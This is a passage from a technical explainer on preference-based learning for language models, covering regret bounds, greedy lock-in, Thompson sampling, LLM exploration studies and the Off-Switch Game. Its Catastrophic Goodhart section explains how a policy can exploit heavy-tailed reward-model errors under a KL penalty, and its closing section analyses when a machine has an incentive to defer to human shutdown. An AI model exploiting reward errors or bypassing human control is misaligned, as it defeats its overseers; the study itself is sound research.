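The same method works without the Bradley-Terry model. Wu and colleagues estimate the probability that one reply beats another, and look for an equilibrium between two policies, where each maximizes the probability that its reply is preferred to the other's, minus a KL penalty. The equilibrium policy has the same form as before, but the utility of a reply is replaced by its probability of beating a reply drawn from the policy itself. For the three groups of pizza voters and a uniform reference, each topping gets probability one-third at every value of $\eta$, so the policy stays random even when the penalty is weak.

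The regret is again logarithmic in $T$, whereas earlier results for such preferences implied only a $\sqrt T$ bound. The dependence on $\eta$ is worse, with a factor as large as $\eta^3e^{9\eta}$. *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (Wang, Hong and Wang, 2026) reduced this factor to $\eta e^{\eta}$ by analysing the same algorithm more closely.

### Simulations of plug-in and optimistic policies

Wu and colleagues compared the plug-in policy with optimistic policies, which add a bonus to uncertain estimates before using the same formula. The simulations had six actions, linear models and $\eta=1$, with five runs per method. All methods converged at similar rates, but the plug-in policy's total regret was slightly higher. The plug-in policy also converged at $\eta=2$ and $\eta=3$. These tests cover only strong to moderate penalties, where the theoretical guarantees are strongest.

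Wang and colleagues tried values of $\eta$ from 0.5 to 2,000 in a small problem with three contexts, three actions and five candidate reward functions. The learner observed numerical rewards, and each result averaged ten runs of 5,000 rounds. For small and moderate $\eta$, the plug-in policy had much lower regret than the optimistic one. As $\eta$ grew and the penalty weakened, the plug-in policy sometimes settled on a bad action, and the optimistic policy came to have lower regret.

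The results of the two studies differ on which method is better under a strong penalty. The size of the bonus may explain the difference, since too large a bonus wastes rounds on actions already known to be poor. Neither study involved a language model.

### The greedy limit

Wang and colleagues also proved a bound without the eluder dimension. For both rewards and Bradley-Terry comparisons, it is of order

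$$\eta\,e^{2\eta}\,\ln T\,\ln(NT/\delta).$$

The ratio limit implies that the probabilities any two candidate policies assign to an action differ by a factor of at most $e^{2\eta}$. Data from every earlier policy are therefore informative about the next one, however complicated the set of candidate functions. The corresponding bound for an optimistic policy has $d$ in place of $e^{2\eta}\ln T$. With 5,000 rounds, $e^{2\eta}\ln T$ is about 63 at $\eta=1$ and 190,000 at $\eta=5$, so the plug-in policy has the better guarantee only if the penalty is strong or $d$ is very large.

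Both bounds for the plug-in policy become uninformative in the greedy limit. The factor $\eta e^{2\eta}$ alone reaches a million at about $\eta=6$. Because utilities lie between 0 and 1, a bound of that size over a million rounds rules nothing out.

Wu and colleagues leave open whether the exponential is necessary, and a better proof might replace it. But no proof could keep regret logarithmic as $\eta$ grows without limit. *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (Ji, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows this for a learner that observes numerical rewards for $K$ actions in a single state. Once $\eta$ exceeds $\sqrt{T/K}$, every learning rule has a penalised regret of order $\sqrt{KT}$ on some problem, up to a logarithmic factor. With 100 actions and a million rounds, the threshold is $\eta=100$. Below the threshold, an optimistic rule achieves regret of order $\eta K\ln^2T$,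 which is close to the best possible.

Fixed datasets have a similar threshold. *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (2026) proves that the lowest guaranteed regret from $n$ observations shrinks like $\eta/n$ under a strong penalty but only like $1/\sqrt n$ under a weak one. The rate changes when $n$ is roughly $\eta^2$ times the product of the number of states, the number of actions and a coverage coefficient. If that product is 100, the faster rate needs more than about 100 observations at $\eta=1$ and more than about a million at $\eta=100$.

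In the online algorithm, the reference policy supplies half of all replies, which keeps every action in the data. The regret does not count these replies, but a service that showed users both replies would also incur the losses from them. Logarithmic regret is possible without these draws, since the version that Wang and colleagues analyse for numerical rewards takes every action from the current policy. That policy still explores, because it gives each action at least $e^{-\eta}$ times its reference probability. This factor is 37% at $\eta=1$ and 0.005% at $\eta=10$.

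### Penalised regret and utility

A low penalised regret can go with a large loss of utility. If the estimates in the running example are exactly right, the penalised values at $\eta=1$ with a uniform reference are:

| Policy | Average utility | KL divergence | Penalised value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plug-in | 1.81 | 0.27 | 1.54 |
| Uniform | 1.19 | 0 | 1.19 |
| Greedy | 2.20 | 1.10 | 1.10 |

The greedy policy has the highest utility, but it does worse than picking replies blindly by the penalised measure. The plug-in policy has no penalised regret here, but it loses 0.39 in utility at every choice, and more data will not change this loss.

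A developer who cares only about utility could weaken the penalty, but this would also weaken the guarantee. With six actions and a uniform reference, the developer needs an $\eta$ of about 8 to keep the loss due to randomising below about 0.1 on every problem, and $\eta e^{2\eta}$ is then about 70 million. The penalised measure is appropriate if closeness to the reference is valuable in itself, for example because it preserves fluency or variety. If the penalty is only a precaution against errors in the estimates, the regret in the bound includes a loss for abandoning that precaution even when the estimates are right.

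Kang proposes using the plug-in policy to collect comparisons, then judging the fitted utilities separately by the ordinary regret of the greedy choice. Under Kang's assumptions, this regret falls exponentially with the number of comparisons in a fixed dataset drawn from the reference policy. In online learning, its expected total stays bounded however long learning continues. Greedy regret can fall this fast because it reaches zero as soon as the right reply ranks first, while penalised regret remains until every probability is right.

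Kang's simulation reused the six-action design with $\eta$ between 1 and 3, and the greedy choice was almost always right well before round 100. The problem was favourable because Kang had searched for a case in which the best action led by at least 0.2 in each of 20,000 contexts. The 47th candidate was the first to meet this condition.

The proof also requires the best reply to lead by at least a fixed margin in every candidate utility function, including the false ones. Most ordinary models violate this requirement. If a model's weights can change continuously from values that rank A first to values that rank B first, the two replies must tie somewhere in between. Kang acknowledges that the simulation's model includes such a case, since setting all weights to zero ties every action. The theorem therefore suits a short list of clearly different hypotheses better than a neural network. It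 also assumes that the comparisons cover everything the reference policy might produce, so it gives no guarantee against the greedy policy's failures when comparisons are sparse.

### Heavy-tailed reward errors

The guarantees above assume bounded utilities and a set of candidates that contains the true one. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines the effect of a KL penalty when the learned reward can contain extremely large errors. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential in $t$. If the reference policy's replies have heavy-tailed scores, $Z$ is infinite for every positive $\eta$, so the penalised objective has no maximum, however strong the penalty.

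The proof moves a little probability to replies with enormous scores. Suppose a score above $t$ has probability $1/t^2$. For $t=1{,}000$, raising that probability from one in a million to 1% adds at least 10 to the average score, with a KL divergence of only 0.08. For $t=1{,}000{,}000$, raising it to one in 100,000 also adds at least 10, and the divergence falls to 0.00015. If the extreme scores are errors, true utility hardly changes, because nearly all replies stay the same. With an exponential tail, $e^{-t}$, the same increase in the average score would require a divergence of about 10 at either value of $t$.

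Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors are instead light-tailed and independent of true utility, weakening the penalty raises true utility without limit, as long as true utility has no upper bound. Independence is a strong assumption, and they expect real reward models to violate it. They also point out that their result for heavy-tailed errors shows only that bad policies exist, and that training may not find them.

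They found little sign of heavy tails. They used the reward model Starling 7B-alpha to score 16,000 texts generated by Llama 7B-chat, and the scores looked approximately normal. Scores for random strings of tokens were harder to classify. A search for high-scoring inputs found some, but the language model was so unlikely to produce them that using the best one 1% of the time would result in a KL divergence of 13 and raise the average score by only a few hundredths. These results cover one language model and two small reward models from 2023 or earlier, and the errors could still be harmful even if the scores are light-tailed.

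Large errors can make the penalty ineffective even when scores have an upper limit. The reward model in the earlier example scores replies exactly, except that it gives one in a thousand a false score of 10. True utilities are normally distributed with standard deviation 1. The table shows what the plug-in policy does with these scores and what it does if the developer first caps them all at 3.

| $\eta$ | Falsely scored replies, no cap | True utility, no cap | Falsely scored replies, capped | True utility, capped |
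|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12% | 0.44 | 0.4% | 0.50 |
| 1 | 93% | 0.07 | 1% | 0.97 |
| 2 | almost 100% | 0.00 | 6% | 1.73 |

Best-of-100, which multiplies a reply's probability by at most 100, reached 2.27 on the uncapped scores. The plug-in policy weights a reply that scores 10 by $e^{10\eta}$, or about 22,000 at $\eta=1$. Capping the scores limits that weight, but it also removes the score differences between genuine replies above the cap.

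## Choosing while more preferences can still be collected

With a fixed dataset, a policy can only vary how much weight it gives its estimates. If people keep giving preferences about what the policy shows them, each choice also determines which estimate improves next. The greedy policy doesn't account for this effect and can settle permanently on an inferior action.

### How greedy choice locks in

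Suppose a service starts without data and compares replies A and B with the baseline R once each. A truly beats R 80% of the time and B 90% of the time. From then on the service shows whichever reply has the higher observed win rate, and asks the user whether it beats R. The first six comparisons might go like this:

| Comparison | Reply shown | Result against R | A's win rate | B's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
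| 1 | A | win | 1/1 | – |
| 2 | B | loss | 1/1 | 0/1 |
| 3 | A | win | 2/2 | 0/1 |
| 4 | A | loss | 2/3 | 0/1 |
| 5 | A | loss | 2/4 | 0/1 |
| 6 | A | win | 3/5 | 0/1 |

B's win rate stays at 0 because the service never shows B again, and A's win rate can never fall to 0 because A has already won once. The service therefore shows A forever and loses 0.81 in utility each time. There is an 8% chance that A wins and B loses at the start, so the average regret grows in proportion to the number of choices. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) gives a classic example of the same kind.

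Lock-in happens when a greedy policy underestimates a good action, because it then doesn't show that action and collects no comparisons that could correct the estimate. If the policy overestimates a bad action, it shows that action, and the new comparisons lower the estimate. Pessimism guards against overestimates in a fixed dataset, but it makes lock-in worse because it keeps the policy away from actions it has rarely tried.

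Choosing by posterior mean doesn't prevent lock-in either. In the running example the means are 1.30 for A and 1.04 for B under the normal approximation, so the greedy policy shows A. New comparisons of A with R change only A's mean. Even with unlimited comparisons, the probability that A's mean ever drops below 1.04 is about 28%. In the other 72% of cases the policy never shows B, although B is the better reply in almost a third of them, or 23% of all cases.

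### Sellers who stop learning

Economists met this problem in pricing. Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, treated a seller who does not know the demand for a product as a gambler facing two slot machines with unknown payouts. Each machine is a price, and the seller learns about a price only by charging it. According to Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi (2010), in *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies*, Rothschild showed that even a seller who follows the optimal policy may never fully learn the demand. The seller in that analysis discounts future profits, so an experiment can cost more now than its results are worth later. Lock-in can therefore be reasonable, but the greedy policy is flawed because it never weighs the cost of an experiment against its later value.

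Harrison and colleagues study a seller who updates beliefs correctly but always charges the price with the highest expected profit on the next sale. In one of their examples, the probability of a sale at price $p$ is either $1.4-0.9p$ or $0.8-0.3p$. Both formulas give 50% at a price of 1, so sales at that price cannot distinguish them. If the seller gives the second formula a probability of 2/3, the expected profit is

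$$p\Big[\tfrac13(1.4-0.9p)+\tfrac23(0.8-0.3p)\Big]=p(1-0.5p),$$

which is highest at exactly $p=1$. The seller charges 1, learns nothing, and charges 1 again. The best price is 0.78 under the first formula and 1.33 under the second, so the seller permanently loses 8% or 6% of the achievable profit.

Harrison and colleagues prove that prices can also drift towards this uninformative point from other starting beliefs. Two modified versions of the policy keep the total expected loss bounded however long selling continues. The key step in the proof is showing that the seller learns exponentially fast if the two predictions differ by at least a fixed amount at every price the seller charges.

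### Thompson sampling and optimism

Thompson sampling makes the policy try an action more often when it has a better chance of being the best. With a normal approximation to the posterior, it has four steps:

1. Compute the posterior mean and standard deviation of each action's utility.
2. Draw one number at random from each of these normal distributions.
3. Show the action with the highest draw.
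4. Add the person's answer to the data, refit, and return to step 1.

In the running example the means are 1.30 for A and 1.04 for B, and the standard deviations are $1/\sqrt{17}=0.24$ and $1/\sqrt{1.9}=0.73$. Draws of 1.2 for A and 1.5 for B would lead the policy to show B. The difference between the two draws has mean 0.26 and standard deviation 0.76, so B comes out ahead about 37% of the time. This is also the posterior probability that B is the better reply. (With the exact posterior it is 48%, because the means are then almost equal.)

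An optimistic policy instead adds a bonus for uncertainty to each estimate:

1. Compute each action's mean and standard deviation as before.
2. Add a multiple of the standard deviation to the mean, which gives an upper bound.
3. Show the action with the highest upper bound.
4. Add the answer to the data, refit, and return to step 1.

With a multiple of 1.96, the upper bounds are 1.78 for A and 2.46 for B, so the policy shows B. Any multiple above 0.55 gives the same choice. If B truly beats R only 70% of the time and the new answers follow that rate, B has 23 wins in 30 after 20 more comparisons. Its upper bound then equals A's, and the policy begins to favour A. If A's true win rate is 80%, showing B in those 20 comparisons loses about 11 units of utility relative to showing A. If B's true win rate is 90%, the policy gains 0.81 each time it shows B instead of A. Versions with a regret guarantee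 usually raise the multiple slowly over time, so that they eventually retry an action they have stopped choosing.

Thompson sampling and the optimistic policy both sacrifice utility now to choose better later. Thompson sampling gives up about 0.10 per choice and the optimistic policy 0.26, measured by the current posterior means. If only one choice remains, there is no later choice for the information to improve, so the greedy policy is best, as in the Bayesian argument.

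Exploring at random is simpler than Thompson sampling but wastes trials. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2018) describes three actions that have succeeded in 600 of 1,000 trials, 400 of 1,000 and 1 of 3. A greedy policy will probably never try the third action again. An epsilon-greedy policy divides its random trials equally, so it tries the second action as often as the third, although the second is almost certainly not the best. With the tutorial's uniform prior, the third action has about an 18% chance of having a success rate above 0.6. Thompson sampling would therefore try it in about 18% of rounds and almost never try the second.

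### Showing two actions at once

In these examples, each new comparison is between one reply and R. Services that collect preferences usually choose both replies, which researchers call a dueling bandit problem. The policy must then also select a reply to show beside the one it ranks highest.

Choosing two actions per round also requires a new definition of regret. *Tree-Guided Identify-Then-Exploit* (2026) distinguishes two kinds for the case where one action beats every other. Weak regret is zero in a round if at least one of the two actions is the best one, while strong regret is zero only if both are. Weak regret suits a user who reads both replies and keeps the better one. It lets the policy explore with little regret, since the policy can keep its favourite in one position and experiment in the other. Strong regret suits a person who experiences the results of both actions, such as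 a patient who tries two treatments in turn.

Strong regret creates a difficulty for Thompson sampling. A good policy must eventually show the best action beside itself, but that comparison provides no information. If the policy settles on pairing a mediocre action with itself, it will never discover the mistake. Wu and Liu (2016), in *Double Thompson Sampling for Dueling Bandits*, address this by sampling twice. Their method keeps a separate posterior for every pair's win rate and does not assume that utilities exist. In each round it does the following:

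1. Use upper bounds on the win rates to discard actions that are unlikely to beat the most others.
2. Draw a win rate for every pair, and take the remaining action that beats the most others under those draws.
3. Draw new win rates against this first action, and take the action with the highest draw as the second. The first action also takes part, with a fixed win rate of 50%.
4. In step 3, leave out any action that already beats the first with high confidence, because that comparison would add little.

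In the running example, A and B both beat R convincingly, and nobody has compared them with each other. Under a uniform prior, the method is equally likely to take A or B first. If it takes A, B's new draw exceeds 50% half the time, so the method shows A beside B in half of these rounds and A beside itself in the rest. The Bradley-Terry model would use the comparisons with R to predict how B fares against A. This method does not, so it needs more data but avoids errors when preferences do not fit a single scale.

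With $K$ actions and $T$ rounds, Wu and Liu prove that regret is at most of order $K^2\ln T$. If one action beats all others and a further condition rules out certain ties, the bound improves to order $K\ln T+K^2\ln\ln T$. For 100 actions and a million rounds, the two expressions are about 138,000 and 28,000, ignoring constant factors. The $K^2$ factor reflects the number of pairs, so a method that treats pairs separately is impractical when the actions are all the replies a language model could write.

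Novoseller, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, extend the idea to sequences of actions. Their agent draws two complete sets of utilities and two models of how actions change the state. It works out the best policy for each draw, carries out both policies, and asks which sequence the person prefers. It then has to work out which steps were responsible for the answer, for which the main version uses Bayesian linear regression. With $S$ states and $A$ actions, regret over $T$ steps eventually grows no faster than

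$$S\sqrt{2AT\ln A},$$

so the average regret per step shrinks like $1/\sqrt T$. The proof assumes that the probability of preferring a sequence rises linearly with its advantage in utility, whereas the Bradley-Terry model has an S-shaped curve.

In simulations of three tasks with 100 runs each, this method clearly outperformed an earlier preference-based method that explores with random actions, and was competitive with a method that was given the numerical rewards. One task, RiverSwim, has a small reward that is easy to find and a larger one further away. Most versions did better on RiverSwim with slightly noisy preferences than with nearly noiseless ones, because consistent answers in favour of the small reward made it harder for the agent to leave that reward.

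### Choosing which replies people compare

Computing a reward posterior and sampling from it is intractable for large language models (*Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs*, 2024), so researchers approximate the posterior with an ensemble of reward models and treat a randomly chosen member as a sample.

Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, tested this with the small language model Gemini Nano. For each prompt the model wrote 100 candidate replies, and an exploration rule chose two of them for comparison. A larger reward model, trained on human preferences, supplied the answers in place of people. The study compared four rules:

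- Passive exploration takes two random replies.
- Boltzmann exploration favours replies with high estimated utility and ignores uncertainty.
- Infomax takes the pair on which ten small reward networks disagree most.
- Double Thompson sampling picks two of these networks at random and takes the favourite reply of each.

After training, best-of-100 selection with the learned reward model produced the replies for evaluation. Double Thompson sampling performed best, matching the result of 30,000 passive comparisons with only about a tenth as many. Boltzmann exploration was the best of the rules without uncertainty estimates, but it still fell well short of double Thompson sampling. It worked best at low temperatures, where it is close to greedy. Infomax did very well early on and then fell behind, possibly because it kept resolving disagreements about replies already known to be poor.

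One prompt shows what looks like lock-in. The simulated judge preferred one reply to another 57.5% of the time. The reward model trained with double Thompson sampling wrongly favoured the second reply at some points, but its uncertainty range still included the right answer, and it recovered. The model trained with Boltzmann exploration still had the order wrong after 40,000 comparisons. The researchers selected this one prompt, so it illustrates the mechanism but doesn't show how common it is.

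In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) updated both the language model and the reward model after each batch of 64 comparisons. They used a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and 200,000 training prompts. The model generated 16 replies to each prompt, and the algorithm chose the pair whose predicted win rate varied most across an ensemble of 100 small networks. With fewer than 20,000 labels, the algorithm matched ordinary offline training on 200,000 labels.

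This tenfold gain reflects two changes, since the offline baseline neither updated its policy during data collection nor chose informative pairs. A version that updated continuously but compared random pairs also did much better than the baseline, though not as well as the full algorithm. Asghari and colleagues also project a thousandfold gain at a million labels, but they get that figure by extrapolating the offline curve from 200,000 labels to a billion, which is much too far for the projection to be strong evidence.

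Their selection rule is essentially infomax, which had lost to double Thompson sampling two years earlier. The setting may explain the difference, though neither study tests this. The earlier study always drew its candidates from the same unimproved model, so many were poor. The later one drew them from a model that kept improving, so the disagreements being resolved were more likely to be about replies worth choosing.

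In both studies, the same simulated judge supplied the training labels and scored the final replies. The results show how quickly a model can learn the preferences of that judge, whose answers follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly. Human raters may tire, disagree systematically or change their minds, and they may find informative pairs harder to judge.

*Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) proposes an exploration scheme whose regret bound is polynomial in all the model's parameters. The bounds for the plug-in policy grow exponentially as the KL penalty weakens, so such a scheme has a stronger guarantee when the policy is nearly greedy.

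### When greedy learning is enough

Exploration is unnecessary if greedy choices happen to produce varied data anyway. Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi (2017), in *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits*, prove this for two actions whose rewards depend linearly on a list of features $X$ describing each user. Their main condition is covariate diversity. For every direction $u$, the matrix

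$$\mathbb{E}\big[XX^{\top}\,\mathbf 1\{X^{\top}u\ge0\}\big]$$

must have a smallest eigenvalue above some fixed positive number. In other words, users on either side of any dividing line through the origin must still vary in every direction. Whatever the current estimates are, each action then reaches a varied group of users, and regret grows only logarithmically under a standard condition on close calls.

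Suppose half of the users are novices with $X=1$, half are experts with $X=-1$, and each reply's utility is $X$ times an unknown weight. A policy that underrates a reply for novices overrates it for experts. It shows the reply to experts and corrects its estimate of the weight, which also corrects the reply's estimated utility for novices.

Even a constant feature, which would let one reply be better for everybody, violates the condition, because a line can then have all users on one side. The running example has only one state and therefore no diversity. With more than two actions, or without diversity, Bastani and colleagues guarantee only that the greedy policy succeeds with some positive probability. They therefore propose Greedy-First, which starts greedily, tests whether the estimates are converging at the expected rate, and begins to explore only if they are not.

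In a study of 524 public datasets by Bietti and colleagues, the greedy policy had lower regret than a wide range of exploring methods on more than 400. This is substantial evidence that exploration often loses more reward than it gains in practice. Slivkins and colleagues, who cite a later version of the study, describe the results of large-scale experiments as mixed. The 524 datasets also contain numerical rewards for varied cases, so they provide little evidence about comparisons of replies to a single prompt.

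Slivkins and colleagues give an exact condition for problems with a finite list of possible reward functions. A problem is self-identifiable if learning the true value of any inferior action proves that it is inferior. Suppose the true utilities are 1.39 for A and 2.20 for B. If the list also contains a decoy, here a function with 1.39 for A and 1.00 for B, the greedy policy can learn A's value perfectly and still rank A first. If instead every function on the list gives its best action a utility of at least 2, a value of 1.39 proves that A is not the best, and the policy switches to another action.

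If self-identifiability holds, the greedy policy's regret grows at most logarithmically. Otherwise, after trying each action once, the policy has a positive probability of choosing a decoy forever. That probability can be very small, so this theoretical failure may hardly matter over a realistic number of choices. Self-identifiability also gives little reason to prefer the greedy policy, because any reasonable algorithm succeeds when it holds.

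When they apply the theory to common models, Slivkins and colleagues find that greedy learning fails on almost all problems with linear rewards and a single state. With many states, it can succeed if the states are diverse and the model has a fixed set of parameters, so that what the policy learns in one state carries over to others. They also cite work showing that greedy learning does well when very many actions are nearly optimal. This may apply to language models, since most prompts have many good replies and settling on one of them sacrifices little reward.

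The guarantees proved by Wu and colleagues and by Kang do not belong on this list, because their algorithms collect data by choosing actions at random around a reference policy.

### Asking before acting

Instead of trying an uncertain action on a user, a system can ask someone about it first. The benefit is again the value of information. Let $m$ be the difference between the two posterior means and $s$ the standard deviation of the difference in utility. If the system could learn both true utilities before choosing, its expected gain would be

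$$\mathbb{E}[\max(u_A,u_B)]-\max(\bar u_A,\bar u_B)=s\big[\varphi(z)-z\,(1-\Phi(z))\big],\qquad z=\frac ms,$$

where $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. With $m=0.26$ and $s=0.76$ the gain is about 0.19, so asking pays if it costs less than that. (The exact posterior gives about 0.26.) If the same choice will come up 100 times, the answer is worth 19. A greedy policy treats its estimates as the truth, so by its own calculation asking never has any value.

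Real answers are less informative than the true utilities. If people compare A and B directly and their answers follow the Bradley-Terry model, the gains per later choice are roughly:

| Information | Gain |
|---|---|
| One comparison of A and B | 0.01 |
| Ten comparisons | 0.12 |
| Both true utilities | 0.19 |

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) applies this reasoning to human control of machines. A robot is considering an action with utility $U$, which the person knows but the robot does not. The robot can act immediately, switch itself off for a utility of 0, or announce the action and let the person decide whether to switch the robot off. A person who always decides correctly allows the action exactly when $U$ is positive, so deferring is worth $\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)]$. This is never less than $\max(\mathbb{E}[U],0)$, the value of the better of the other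 two options, and it is strictly greater if the robot thinks $U$ could be either positive or negative.

The running example fits this game if $U$ is the utility of A minus that of B, and "switching off" means showing B instead. The expected value is 0.26 if the robot shows A immediately and 0.46 if it lets a perfectly reliable person decide. The difference is the same 0.19 as before. The robot has a reason to defer only because it is uncertain, so it has no reason to defer under a greedy policy, which treats $\bar u_A-\bar u_B=0.26$ as certain.

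The main objection is that the result depends on the person's reliability. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that the incentive to defer weakens as the person makes more mistakes. If the person decides wrongly with probability $e$ regardless of the stakes, deferring in the example is worth $0.46-0.65e$, which beats showing A immediately only if $e$ is below about 30%. If the person's decisions are as noisy as a single Bradley-Terry comparison, deferring gains just 0.01, so even a small loss of utility from asking would outweigh it. Deferring to a panel of ten would be far more useful.

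A second problem is that the system calculates the value of asking from its own posterior, which may be confidently wrong. In the college-admissions example, after enough comparisons, the system is almost certain that it should leave out the Pell Grant information, so it would calculate almost no value in asking again. But asking how much the information matters to each group would be worth 1.2 per choice.
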